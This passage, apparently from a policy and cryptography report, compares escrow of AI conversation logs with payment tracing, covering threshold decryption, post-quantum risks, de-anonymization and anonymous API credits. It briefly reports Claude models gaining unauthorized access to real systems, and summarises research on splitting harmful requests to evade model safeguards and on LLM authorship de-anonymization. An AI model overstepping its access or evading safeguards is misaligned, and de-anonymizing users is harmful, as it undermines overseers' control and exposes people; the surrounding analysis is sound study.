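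To form the public key, each trustee publishes 2 raised to the power of its secret number. The product of these values, 2, 4 and 16, is 128, which again leaves a remainder of 13. Each trustee also publishes 2 raised to the power of its slope, so that everyone can check the points they receive. The trustees should commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's, or the last to publish could influence the public key.

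A trustee might later return a wrong partial result, by mistake or to sabotage an investigation. To prevent this, trustee 1 publishes 2¹⁰, which leaves 12, when the system starts. When it returns 13 for the ciphertext value 16, it has to prove that the exponent that turns 2 into 12 also turns 16 into 13, without revealing the exponent:

1. The trustee picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8 and 16³, which leaves 2.
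2. The investigator replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The trustee answers 3 + 2 · 10 = 23, which leaves 1.
4. The investigator checks that 2¹ equals 8 · 12² and that 16¹ equals 2 · 13². Both hold after division by 23.

The random number 3 hides the share. A trustee with a false result could pass the check only by guessing the challenge in advance. The chance of guessing it is one in eleven here and practically zero with the large numbers used in practice.

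Trustees can also renew their shares without changing the public key. They jointly generate a random line through zero, say 4z, and add its values to their shares. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, which still encode 7. A thief who copied trustee 1's old share last year and trustee 3's new one today would calculate 7 · 10 + 5 · 6 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 7. Renewal only helps if the trustees delete their old shares, including any backups.

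Each conversation has its own symmetric key, so opening one does not help an investigator open another. The trustees could also limit the damage from stolen shares by generating a new joint key every month. Someone who stole enough shares of the March key could then read only the March conversations. Once the retention period for March ended, the trustees could destroy their shares of the March key, and any copies of the conversations that the developer had failed to delete would stay unreadable.

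The US government has no finished standard for these methods yet. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, called for submissions of threshold schemes, including ones for decryption and key generation, to build a public body of reference material (NIST, 2026). It scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October. Brandao (2025) wrote in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* that submitters must prove their schemes secure against participants who actively break the rules. They must also give technical arguments for security against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt during the process.

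### What a million records would cost

Suppose each record holds 10 kilobytes of text, so a million records take up 10 gigabytes. With elliptic-curve ElGamal, the locked key, its proof and the symmetric cipher's overhead add about 200 bytes per record, or 0.2 gigabytes in total, an increase of 2%. At two cents per gigabyte per month, the developer would pay less than half a cent a month for the extra storage.

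Assume also that one elliptic-curve multiplication takes 50 microseconds on one processor core, that locking a record takes five multiplications, and that AES encrypts a gigabyte per second. Locking a million records would then take about four and a half minutes. If a trustee needs eight multiplications to check a request, compute its partial result and prove that result correct, it could process a million records in under seven minutes.

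These figures are rough, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, the computing required would not discourage mass openings. A trustee could do its part for the twenty million conversations in the OpenAI copyright case in a little over two hours on one core. *Track me if you can* points out that, in payments, splitting the power to trace limits who may trace but not how much they may trace. If the trustees' software approves requests automatically, an order for everyone's conversations takes hardly more work than an order for one person's.

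### What splitting the key cannot prevent

The cryptography stops protecting a conversation once somebody has decrypted it. An investigator can copy the text, lose it, or pass it to another agency, and the trustees can't take it back.

Decrypting a record also doesn't prove that the text is genuine. The developer's server does the encrypting, and it could encrypt an edited conversation or nonsense. Chaudhary and Ivey-Law require the user to attach a proof of correct encryption, but payment software can check the data against the rules for a valid transaction. There are no comparable rules for checking what a chatbot answered on a given day. A proof could show that the encrypted text matches a commitment the developer made that day, but not that the developer committed to the real answer. Anyone with the public key could also fabricate a record that decrypts correctly, so the developer has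 to sign the real ones. Showing that no records are missing is a separate problem.

Secret collusion is harder to deal with. If the threshold is two, any two trustees can decrypt a record on a laptop, and the ciphertext looks the same afterward. In *SeDe*, they also need the revoker to remove the inner layer. The revoker is supposed to publish a signed request first, but a quorum could agree to answer a private request instead. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such collusion in ordinary threshold schemes.

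*Traceable threshold encryption*, which Boneh, Partap and Rotem introduced in 2024, is a partial answer. It deals with trustees who pool their shares in a "decryption box", a device or program that decrypts whatever its owner gives it. An investigator who obtains a box can identify at least one of the trustees whose shares it contains.

Each trustee's share is a long row of small keys, each either a left key or a right key, in a pattern that differs for each trustee. A ciphertext belongs to one position in the row and has a left half and a right half. Enough trustees together can decrypt it with any mix of left and right keys. To trace colluders, the investigator gives their box a ciphertext with a spoiled right half. If all the colluders have left keys at that position, the box can't detect the damage and decrypts as usual. By testing many positions, the investigator recovers enough of the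 pattern to name a colluder.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues strengthened the idea against disguised ciphertexts. They also prevented anyone from creating a ciphertext that decrypts to different texts depending on which trustees take part, which could cause problems if the text were used in court. One of their two constructions produces ciphertexts of two group elements (the basic numbers of the scheme), compared with twelve for the other, but its public key grows with the square of the number of trustees. That growth is a problem for a blockchain with thousands of participants but hardly matters for a log escrow with five trustees.

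It would catch trustees who sold a decryption device on the black market. A more likely abuse of a log escrow is that two trustees decrypt one journalist's conversation as a favor to an official and hand over only the text, which leaves no device to test. The setup procedure also generates every trustee's keys, so the scheme again needs a dealer unless the trustees can run the setup jointly.

### How long the lock has to last

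A conversation about an illness or a crime may stay sensitive for decades, and ElGamal encryption may not stay secure that long. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key, just as anyone can work out the 7 from the 13. The attacker would not need any trustee's help, even if the trustees had destroyed their shares years earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned on December 2 that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

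Three days later, in a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They named no algorithm, so it is unclear whether ElGamal is affected, but anyone choosing encryption for new logs now has a strong reason not to rely on ElGamal alone.

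The symmetric layer is less worrying. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, and said the attack affected no production systems.

The obvious replacement for ElGamal is ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on a secret key, but its decryption is harder to split among trustees. As *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) describes, the recipient decrypts a message, encrypts it again, and compares the result with the original ciphertext. Trustees would have to do these steps jointly without any of them seeing the decrypted message, which takes much more computation than raising a number to a power, as in ElGamal. They might tolerate the delay if they rarely need to decrypt logs.

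A designer can avoid the problem by splitting each conversation's symmetric key instead, much as Concordium splits its identifiers. The server makes Shamir shares of that key and encrypts one share to each trustee's ML-KEM public key. The trustees decrypt their shares with their private keys, and the investigator combines them. This assembles a complete key, but it opens only that conversation. This design also makes a departing trustee harder to replace, because the successor needs the old private key to decrypt the trustee's shares for old records.

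It takes more space too. An ML-KEM ciphertext is 1,088 bytes at the middle security level and about 1,568 at the highest, according to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) and the storage benchmark. Allowing 48 bytes for each encrypted share, and the same 10 gigabytes of text, a million records would need this much extra storage:

| How the server locks the record key | Three trustees | Five trustees |
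|---|---|---|
| Threshold ElGamal | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| A share for each trustee, ML-KEM-768 | 3.4 GB | 5.7 GB |
| A share for each trustee, ML-KEM-1024 | 4.9 GB | 8.1 GB |

ML-KEM is new and is based on the mathematics of lattices, which are grids of points. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some lattice problems with outside cryptographers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM than the best earlier attacks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects the attack to improve, though, and recommends the highest security level an application can support. It also encourages hybrids,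 which combine two different kinds of mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

CIRG and the NSA both want systems that can switch cryptographic algorithms quickly, which is hard to do with a log escrow. The developer can't re-encrypt old conversations because it can't read them, and asking the trustees to decrypt them all would defeat the purpose of the escrow. The developer can add a new layer of encryption over the old ciphertexts without decrypting them, but this only protects against later theft, not against someone who has already copied them.

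## Where an AI conversation differs from a payment

A split key works the same way whatever the server encrypts with it. But payment tracing also relies on properties of money, and AI conversations share only some of them. Every payment has two parties and an amount, a bank can sign a coin without seeing it, and the books have to balance.

### A conversation has no natural edges

A court can specify exactly which payment it wants traced, such as the coin a certain shop deposited on Tuesday. The complete record is a payer, a payee and an amount. A conversation with a chatbot may be one question or three hundred messages over a month, and what matters may become clear only when several conversations are read together.

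Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this matters for misuse. They divided two harmful tasks into smaller requests that looked harmless and tried them on nine models. Attempts that put all the requests in a single prompt succeeded 18.7% of the time on average. Sending the requests one after another in the same conversation raised this to 26%, and starting a new session for each raised it to 37.4%. Splitting made little difference for two of the models, but for the others, an order covering one session could give an investigator only a harmless-looking fragment.

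The log also doesn't record what users do with an answer outside the AI service, such as copying it onto paper, sending it to a friend or acting on it. A payment ledger similarly stops tracking money once someone withdraws it as banknotes, so the analogy partly holds. But the banknotes are worth only the amount withdrawn, while many people can use the same answer.

### The text is itself the secret

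In a payment, the secret is mainly the link between Alice and the coin. If Alice asks a chatbot about an illness, her name is only a small part of what she wants to hide. The conversation may cover her symptoms, her medication and why she hasn't told her husband. A payment to a clinic also suggests an illness, but payments rarely reveal this much. Abdalla reports that people sometimes share more with AI services than they would with a search engine.

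Opening an AI conversation exposes the people the user discussed in it, such as a husband, even if they have never used the service. Tracing a digital coin also reveals someone else, the shop that accepted it, but a shop expects somebody to keep a record of its sales.

Trustees in a payment scheme can reveal a single fact and nothing else, while trustees who open a conversation release a whole document, most of which may be irrelevant to the case. Identity escrow is enough for a coin, but it would leave the text of a conversation readable.

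### A model cannot answer a sealed envelope

Chaum's bank signs a coin without seeing it, as if through a sealed envelope. *Two faces of blindness* explains that, to protect the customer, a blind signature must both hide the coin and prevent the bank from matching it to the envelope later. Otherwise, the bank could sign every envelope slightly differently, remember which was which, and recognize each signature when the coin came back.

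An AI service has to see its customers' requests, even if it can't tell which customer sent each one. *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal by Crapis and Buterin on a forum for developers of the Ethereum blockchain, describes how a customer could deposit money once and then pay for thousands of requests anonymously. Each request comes with a proof that the customer has enough credit. The provider can't tell who sent a request or whether two requests came from the same person, but it still reads every prompt. The design relies on this, because it lets the provider destroy part of a customer's deposit if a prompt breaks the provider's rules.

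A model can run on encrypted text, but *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) describes the available methods as too expensive for normal use. Isolated hardware can also hide prompts from the machine's operator, but according to the paper it works only with certain models or providers.

The comparison with payments also fails for most AI services today. A bank can't leak a serial number it never saw, but an AI developer usually has the prompt in readable form for at least a moment and could leak it.

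### Suspicion about text depends on interpretation

The payment tracing that *Track me if you can* describes starts with evidence from outside the payment system, such as a financial intelligence report. A company may report a ransom, or a bank may notice that a customer who earns $2,000 a month receives $9,900 every day. People can agree on the amounts even if they disagree about whether the transfers are innocent.

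A worried parent, a novelist and a poisoner could all ask, in exactly the same words, which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Isak and Dressman point out that users can make a worrying request look innocent by claiming to be students doing research. Users who make dark jokes or write fiction can also look guilty when they aren't.

A trustee's job is harder with AI conversations than with payments. If investigators want to trace a ransom, the trustee can ask for the victim's report. But if they want to open a conversation because software flagged it as alarming, the trustee has to either trust the software or read the conversation to decide whether anyone should read it.

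The payment model still works when the investigation begins outside the AI logs. Abdalla describes an American child-safety case in which a ChatGPT user shared some prompts with an undercover FBI officer in an anonymous chat, and the government then asked OpenAI to identify the user. The officer already had the text and a reason to investigate, so nobody had to decide which of millions of conversations looked criminal.

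### A missing conversation leaves no gap

Nobody can remove a payment from a well-designed ledger without being noticed. *Track me if you can* describes a system in which each payment replaces the payer's and payee's old account records with two new ones and includes a proof that the total balance hasn't changed. The ledger rejects any attempt to reuse an old record. If somebody deleted Alice's $50 payment to Bob, Bob would have $50 with no recorded source.

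Unlike money, knowledge stays with whoever passes it on. After a model explains something to Alice, it can still explain it to Bob, and Alice can tell Carol without forgetting it herself. Deleting Alice's conversation also doesn't create an accounting discrepancy, as deleting a payment record could.

For each user, Isak and Dressman's proposed detection method keeps a checklist of the components of known harmful projects and ticks off each one the user has obtained from the model. Obtaining a component again doesn't change the checklist, and no later event removes a tick. An investigator can therefore add up what the surviving records show but, unlike an accountant, can't use subtraction to find out what is missing.

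This part of the analogy does not apply to the content of conversations. Numbering the records or publishing commitments to them can expose later deletions, but neither helps if the developer never recorded the conversation.

### Prompts identify their authors

The text of a conversation can reveal its author, for example through writing style, even after the service has removed the name. Language models have made it possible to identify authors this way with little effort. A coin contains nothing that Chaum's bank could use to identify who withdrew it.

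Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, demonstrated this with anonymous peer reviews. Given one review, their program searches for others by the same person in the manner of a knockout tournament:

1. A small language model converts every review into a list of numbers, and the program keeps the 2,000 reviews whose numbers are closest to the target's.
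2. The program shuffles these into groups of ten. A larger language model picks the two reviews in each group that most resemble the target in style.
3. The winners go into new groups. Three rounds reduce the 2,000 candidates to 400, then 80, then 16.
4. The first choice in each group gets twice as many points as the second, and each round is worth five times as much as the one before. A review that comes first in all three rounds gets 2 + 10 + 50 = 62 points.
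5. The program repeats the tournament five times with different groups and adds up the points, so a good candidate can recover from one unlucky draw.

Each tournament cost about a dollar and took two or three minutes. Zhang and Zhang collected 147,367 reviews from three years of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers' names are secret, so Zhang and Zhang asked nine reviewers to check the results for 25 test cases. The program's top five included another review by the same person in 7 cases (28%), and its top twenty did in 11 (44%). Twenty random picks would include one 0.13% of the time.

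The program did better on older test collections. Its top twenty included another text by the same author for 94% of blog posts and 88% of emails. When Zhang and Zhang removed the knockout rounds, the result for blogs fell to 68%. The email result is less impressive than it looks, because the collection had only 174 authors with 50 emails each, and twenty emails picked at random would include one by the same author about 11% of the time.

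Twenty-five cases from nine people give only a rough success rate. The program also produces only a shortlist of texts, so someone still has to work out which of them, if any, has the same author, and who that is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people by name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each search cost one to four dollars. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide, but the agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted transcripts of their interviews with an AI. Lermen and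 colleagues could not fully verify those matches.

Prompts are harder to attribute than blog posts, since many are short instructions. In the general chats that Pham and colleagues studied, the median conversation contained only 45 words from the user. They considered a customer who has used an AI service under their own name and then switches to a relay that forwards prompts anonymously. The simulated attacker knew who had written the older conversations and tried to match the newest quarter to those people:

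| | Coding agents | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| Known users to find | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
| Users with at least one conversation correctly matched | 50–75% | Up to 10% |
| The same, by random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |

Tools that disguise a user's style or replace names with placeholders barely helped. An attacker needs to recognize only one conversation, so these tools have to work on every conversation.

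At the settings in the table, the attack also assigned somebody else's name to up to 10% of the people who had no earlier history with the service. A match might therefore give an investigator a lead, but it would be poor evidence in court.

The content of a user's messages can be as revealing as their writing style. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent identified a user by name from ChatGPT logs with the names removed, by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic, hints about publications and the dates of career changes. The researchers could confirm that the name was right because the logs came from a group of at most twelve people. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that even brief scientific texts contain clues to their authors that human reviewers miss and language models can use.

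An AI conversation also differs from a payment because its text may identify the user, and this risk grows with time. A log that seems anonymous today may not stay anonymous, because anyone who keeps a readable copy can try again with a better model. The developer could also identify a user from the text without asking the trustees, who would never know.

### One project, five accounts

Suppose fraudsters invent a charity for flood victims. They use five accounts at two AI services, A and B, each with its own content escrow and trustees. They pay for accounts 3 and 5 with the same card and open the others for free under false names. Donors send $40,000 before one of them complains to the police.

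| Account | Use | What a payment tracer recovers | What a log tracer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, service A | Writes the charity's story | Nothing | Nothing, without searching other people's conversations |
| 2, service A | Translates the story | Nothing | Nothing, without the same search |
| 3, service A | Drafts letters to businesses | The card and its owner | The letters, and any question that shows intent |
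| 4, service B | Writes the donation page | Nothing | Nothing, without a search at service B |
| 5, service B | Runs an agent that rents a web address and emails the letters | The card, its owner and the rental payment | Each action, with its time and target |

The payment tracer starts with the donor's transfer and finds the account that received it. From that account, $25,000 went to a second account and the fraudsters withdrew $12,000 in cash, leaving $3,000 in the first. The amounts add up to $40,000, so the tracer knows that no transfer is missing. But the payments don't show whether the card's owner knew that the charity was fake.

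The log tracer can answer that question if the user of account 3 once asked the chatbot how often donors check a charity's registration number. But first the tracer needs the card records to find accounts 3 and 5, and then a legal order that satisfies each service and its trustees.

Accounts 1, 2 and 4 are much harder to find. Their work is on the charity's public website, but the services can't search encrypted conversations for matching text unless they have kept a separate index. Without one, the trustees would have to open a vast number of strangers' conversations. Even if they found the right ones, the requests would look like those of an honest charity. The tracer also wouldn't know when to stop, because nothing in the records shows that there were five accounts.

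The boundary between the two services also matters more for text than for payments. Banks generally can't pool their records, as *Track me if you can* notes, but a transfer from one bank to another identifies the receiving account. When the fraudsters copy the charity's story from service A into service B, neither log necessarily shows where the text came from or went.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Many of the prompts would have looked harmless individually. Anthropic noticed the repetition across accounts, but it traced the campaigns to particular companies mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. In one campaign the accounts also shared payment methods, and in some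 cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Links between accounts favor the payment model because they don't depend on the meaning of text. If users avoid leaving such links, a developer has to compare many customers' conversations to see the pattern. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this by grouping related activity from different accounts. Opening one record at a time under a court order is a poor way to make that comparison.

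### Models that leave no log with anyone

The fraudsters could also avoid the AI services for most of this work. The developers of *open-weight models* publish the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The developers never see the prompts, so there is no log for trustees to open. The police might find conversations on a seized computer, but only if the user saved them and the police already had a suspect.

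A user can download an AI model once and question it privately for years. The closest equivalent in payments is cash, which people can also spend without a record. But they often get it from a bank that records the withdrawal, and they can spend each banknote only once.

Cost somewhat limits the use of private models. One commenter on the proposal by Crapis and Buterin roughly estimated that the hardware for a leading model would cost around $50,000, and found the model on their own machine much weaker than those that far more expensive equipment could run. The cost matters little for a fake charity, because a small model can write and translate letters. Someone with a harder project could plan it on a private model and send a few harmless-looking questions to a hosted one, whose log would then hold only those questions.

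Ordinary warrants to the developer have the same weakness. But it makes escrow harder to justify if a service would otherwise have kept no logs, because the new archive would miss the most careful criminals. It could still catch careless ones, like the man who shared his prompts with an undercover officer, and people who need abilities that only the hosted models have.

### Accounts, bills and agents fit the payment model

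A defender of the payment model could reply that much of a usage log isn't conversation. The log also records who owns each account, the date and amount of each subscription payment, and each API request, which the provider counts and charges for. The analogy holds well for these records.

Crapis and Buterin treat API requests almost exactly like electronic coins. Each request uses one numbered ticket and includes a value

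y = k + a·x

where k is the customer's secret key, a is a secret number that depends on the key and the ticket, and x is a fingerprint of the message. As with a double-spent coin in *Compact E-Cash*, a customer who uses the same ticket for two different messages gives away k.

The customer also proves that their credit covers the request. If they deposit $10 and each request may cost up to 10 cents, they start with 100 tickets. If each request actually costs only 6 cents, they have $4 in refunds after 100 requests, enough for 40 more tickets.

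Bills can also partly make up for the missing conservation rule. If a developer charged a customer for 140 requests but its log holds only 137, an auditor can tell that three records are missing. This doesn't work for free accounts, and it doesn't show whether the text in the 137 records is genuine.

An AI agent's log resembles a ledger more than a chat log does, because other people can observe what the agent does. When an agent books a flight, its log should show which tool it called, with what instructions, when, and what came back. The airline has its own record of the booking, and the bank has one of the payment. If the developer deleted the log entry or changed its date, an investigator could find out by comparing the three records. After an ordinary chat, the only records may be the developer's and the user's.

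Actions also need less interpretation. Isak and Dressman argue that what a model produced and what its tools did are harder to disguise than what the user claimed to want. A user who claims to be testing their own company's security may be lying, but the log shows which computers the agent connected to. The planned review of the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems would depend on this kind of record. A court could also order access to the record of one action, such as an email the agent sent at 2:05 p.m., about as precisely as it can order the tracing of one coin.

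The payment model still fits agents imperfectly. An agent that reads a file may leave no record outside the usage log, and it can read the same file again without using anything up. Agents also handle more private material than most payment systems do. Abdalla notes that tools connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, and all of these could end up in the log. A record of an action's time, tool and target resembles a ledger entry, but the email the agent read before acting needs the same protection as a conversation.

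## Choosing what to record and which parts to lock

The developer can delete some fields of a log entry, leave others readable, and encrypt the rest under one key or several.

### A sample record

Suppose Alice asks an AI agent to book a hotel near the hospital where she is having a biopsy. The developer might store a record like this one, with invented entries:

| Field | Sample entry | Who needs it | What it reveals |
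|---|---|---|---|
| Account | User 48213 | Billing staff; a detective with a suspect | Alice's name, and which other records are hers |
| Payment | $20 a month, card ending 4471 | Billing staff; fraud investigators | Her bank, and other accounts that use the card |
| Time | October 6, 2026, 2:05:09 p.m. | Anyone reconstructing a sequence of events | Her daily routine |
| Model version | Version 6.2, build 914 | Auditors; the developer's engineers | Almost nothing about her |
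| Prompt | "My biopsy is on the 14th. Book a hotel nearby, and don't tell my husband." | Detectives; litigants; safety staff | Her health, her marriage and her plans |
| Answer | "I booked two nights near the hospital." | Auditors; litigants | Much of what the prompt reveals |
| Tool calls | Hotel search; booking for $236 | Incident investigators | Where she will be, and when |
| Safety scores | Fraud 0.01, self-harm 0.12 | Safety staff; anyone reviewing an appeal | What the software suspects her of, rightly or wrongly |

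The model version can stay readable, since thousands of users share it. Payment details don't need to be in this record, because the developer can bill Alice from a separate database.

A single field for tool calls records too little to investigate a serious incident. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides the record of each agent action into eight fields: what the model proposed, which safety rules checked the proposal, whether a person approved it, what actually ran, what changed, which sources the agent had consulted, which software versions it used, and who had delegated the task. If an agent deletes a company's database, who is to blame could depend on whether what ran matched what the model proposed. The paper leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may prohibit logging it. An investigator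 would learn which hotel Alice's agent chose, but not necessarily why.

The developer also has to decide how often to tie an action to an identity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this choice for a national system that China planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. If an agent identifies itself once per session, a hotel website knows that the agent connected, but may be unable to prove that the agent made a particular booking. If the agent identifies itself on every call, the website can prove the booking, but can also link all the agent's calls over time. The Chinese system uses per-call identification for services that require accountability, and lets other services accept calls without identification.

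### Which logs the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems in this category, listed in Annex III, include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that ranks job applicants would normally need logs, but Alice's hotel booking would not.

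Three articles of the EU AI Act set out the logging duties. Their wording here comes from the Act's *Article 12*, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally.

| Article | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
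| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers must keep the logs under their control | Six months |

All three articles apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set these dates in July but did not change the articles. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an updated text of the Act, confirms that people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

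Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, not of every prompt and answer. It sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, who verified the result, and the input that produced a match, but they don't have to include faces that matched nobody.

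Other laws, particularly data protection law, can also override the six-month minimum. But the omnibus lets the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, order a company it supervises to keep data the office needs to check compliance. Such an order might force a company to abandon a policy of deleting everything.

None of the three articles specifies who must be able to read the logs, so a company could probably meet the retention duty with encrypted logs. But Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how their systems operate, and an employer can't do this with logs that only trustees can open.

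American state laws on frontier AI mainly concern the developer's own conduct. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York amended its RAISE Act to align with California's SB 53. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Polk, it mainly requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and that the final law dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits.

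These summaries mention no duty in either state to keep users' conversations. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, a New York incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could provide all this without quoting a user, though without any logs it might struggle to work out what happened.

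The developer of an ordinary chatbot therefore largely decides how much to keep, though a court can, within limits, order it to preserve records for a case.

### Keeping nothing or deleting early

Deletion protects Alice from everyone, including a future government that might pressure the trustees. The developer could delete the record in stages, removing her prompt after a day but keeping the tool's name and the time for six months, which would still show that an agent booked something.

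Deleting text early leaves little for investigations that start late. Alice could also lose evidence that would help her. If somebody shows the police a forged screenshot of a conversation, the developer's record might be the easiest way to prove that she never had that conversation.

### Locking only the identity

Identity escrow replaces the account field with an encrypted identity and leaves the text readable. In *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors*, Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this for national digital identity cards. These cards can use *anonymous credentials*, which let people prove facts about themselves, such as being an adult, without revealing who they are. This anonymity makes cheating easy, because an adult can sell such proofs to teenagers online and no website can tell.

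Their solution is a *cryptographic forensic trail*, in which the user's device encrypts the owner's identity afresh for each proof and attaches it. In an AI service, this could work as follows:

1. Alice's phone proves that she has a valid credential and attaches her encrypted identity to the conversation.
2. The service stores the encrypted identity instead of an account number. Because the encryption is randomized, her next conversation carries a different string of characters, and the service can't link the two by comparing them.
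3. If the police have evidence that the conversation was part of a crime, they ask a judicial body to approve an opening.
4. The police, the judicial body and a digital privacy organization each take part in the decryption, which reveals the name.

In the prototype, the trail adds 13–16% to the computation the user's device needs for each proof, which should be manageable for a smartphone. Mishra and colleagues say that even if the police and the judicial body collude, the privacy organization can detect the misuse and block further use. This does not guarantee that the first improper opening would fail.

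The Chinese system for AI agents divides the same power administratively. The Ministry of Public Security knows people's verified identities, and the State Information Center knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to. Neither can name an agent's owner alone, but no cryptography prevents them from combining their records. He and colleagues, some of whom work for the agencies involved, acknowledge that the state can identify anyone if it can compel both agencies. They argue that doing so at least leaves a procedural record in each. The European proposal looks safer for someone who fears the state, because one of its three participants is outside government.

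Both systems identify the registered owner, who may not be the person responsible. If Bob borrows Alice's phone to plan a fraud, even a lawful opening of the record would identify Alice.

Randomized identities also make it harder to find a particular suspect's records. If a court ordered the service to find all of Alice's conversations, the trustees would have to decrypt the identity on every record to find hers. The developer could avoid this by storing an encrypted linking key for each customer, as Concordium does for its accounts. The trustees could then find all of Alice's records in one operation, so a court would need to treat this operation as a much larger search than opening one record.

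Because the readable text may still give Alice away, identity escrow suits short, impersonal requests better than a conversation about a biopsy.

### Anonymous access without a trustee

A service can also avoid learning the customer's identity. Crapis and Buterin propose ZK API usage credits, in which nobody holds a key that can reveal an honest customer's identity.

To join, Alice deposits money in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract adds a fingerprint of her secret key k to a public list of customers. Each request carries x, the fingerprint of her message, and the value y = k + a·x described earlier, where the secret number a is different for every ticket. It also carries a *nullifier*, which is a fingerprint of a. Like a coin's serial number, the nullifier lets the service recognize a used ticket without learning whose it was. The proof that Alice has enough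 credit also shows that k belongs to a customer on the list.

If Alice uses one ticket for two different messages, both carry the same nullifier, and the service has two points on the same line:

y₁ = k + a·x₁

y₂ = k + a·x₂

Subtracting one equation from the other removes k, which gives

a = (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂)

k = y₁ − a·x₁

For example, suppose the two points are (2, 14) and (6, 34). Then a = (14 − 34)/(2 − 6) = 5, and k = 14 − 5·2 = 4. Real systems do this with very large numbers and keep only remainders. Two messages with different tickets would give the service two equations in three unknowns, so k would stay secret.

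Anyone who works out k can claim the deposit and, more intrusively, calculate the nullifier of every ticket Alice has ever used, since a depends only on k and the ticket number. A service that kept its logs could then pick out all her past messages. Police who found k on her phone could do the same. A software bug that reused a ticket could expose an honest customer's history, with no trustee to stop it.

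An AI developer worries more about prompts that break its rules than about double spending. The service can respond to such a prompt by destroying, or burning, money from a second deposit, the *policy stake*. The service can't claim this money, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations. The blockchain records each burn with the nullifier of the offending request, so outsiders can see how often the service burns deposits.

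The service alone still decides whether a prompt broke the rules, and a customer who wants to remain anonymous would find it hard to appeal. The proposal also doesn't make clear how the contract finds the right deposit, since a nullifier is designed not to point to any customer. The penalty doesn't identify anyone, and losing a $100 stake would do little to deter the fraudsters who raised $40,000 with a fake charity.

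*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2025), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes a simpler design. Suppose Alice buys 1,000 credits. Her software picks a random nullifier, and the service signs a token for 1,000 credits without seeing the nullifier. To make a request that costs 50 credits, she reveals the nullifier and proves that her token holds at least 50. The service records the nullifier and signs a new token worth 950, again without seeing the new token's nullifier or learning her balance.

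The service checks every token before answering, so if Alice tries to spend one twice, it refuses the token and doesn't need to identify her afterward. The tokens also have no permanent secret like k. If her phone deletes spent tokens, the police could seize it without learning which old requests were hers. The service couldn't link her purchases to her spending even with a quantum computer, although a quantum computer could forge tokens.

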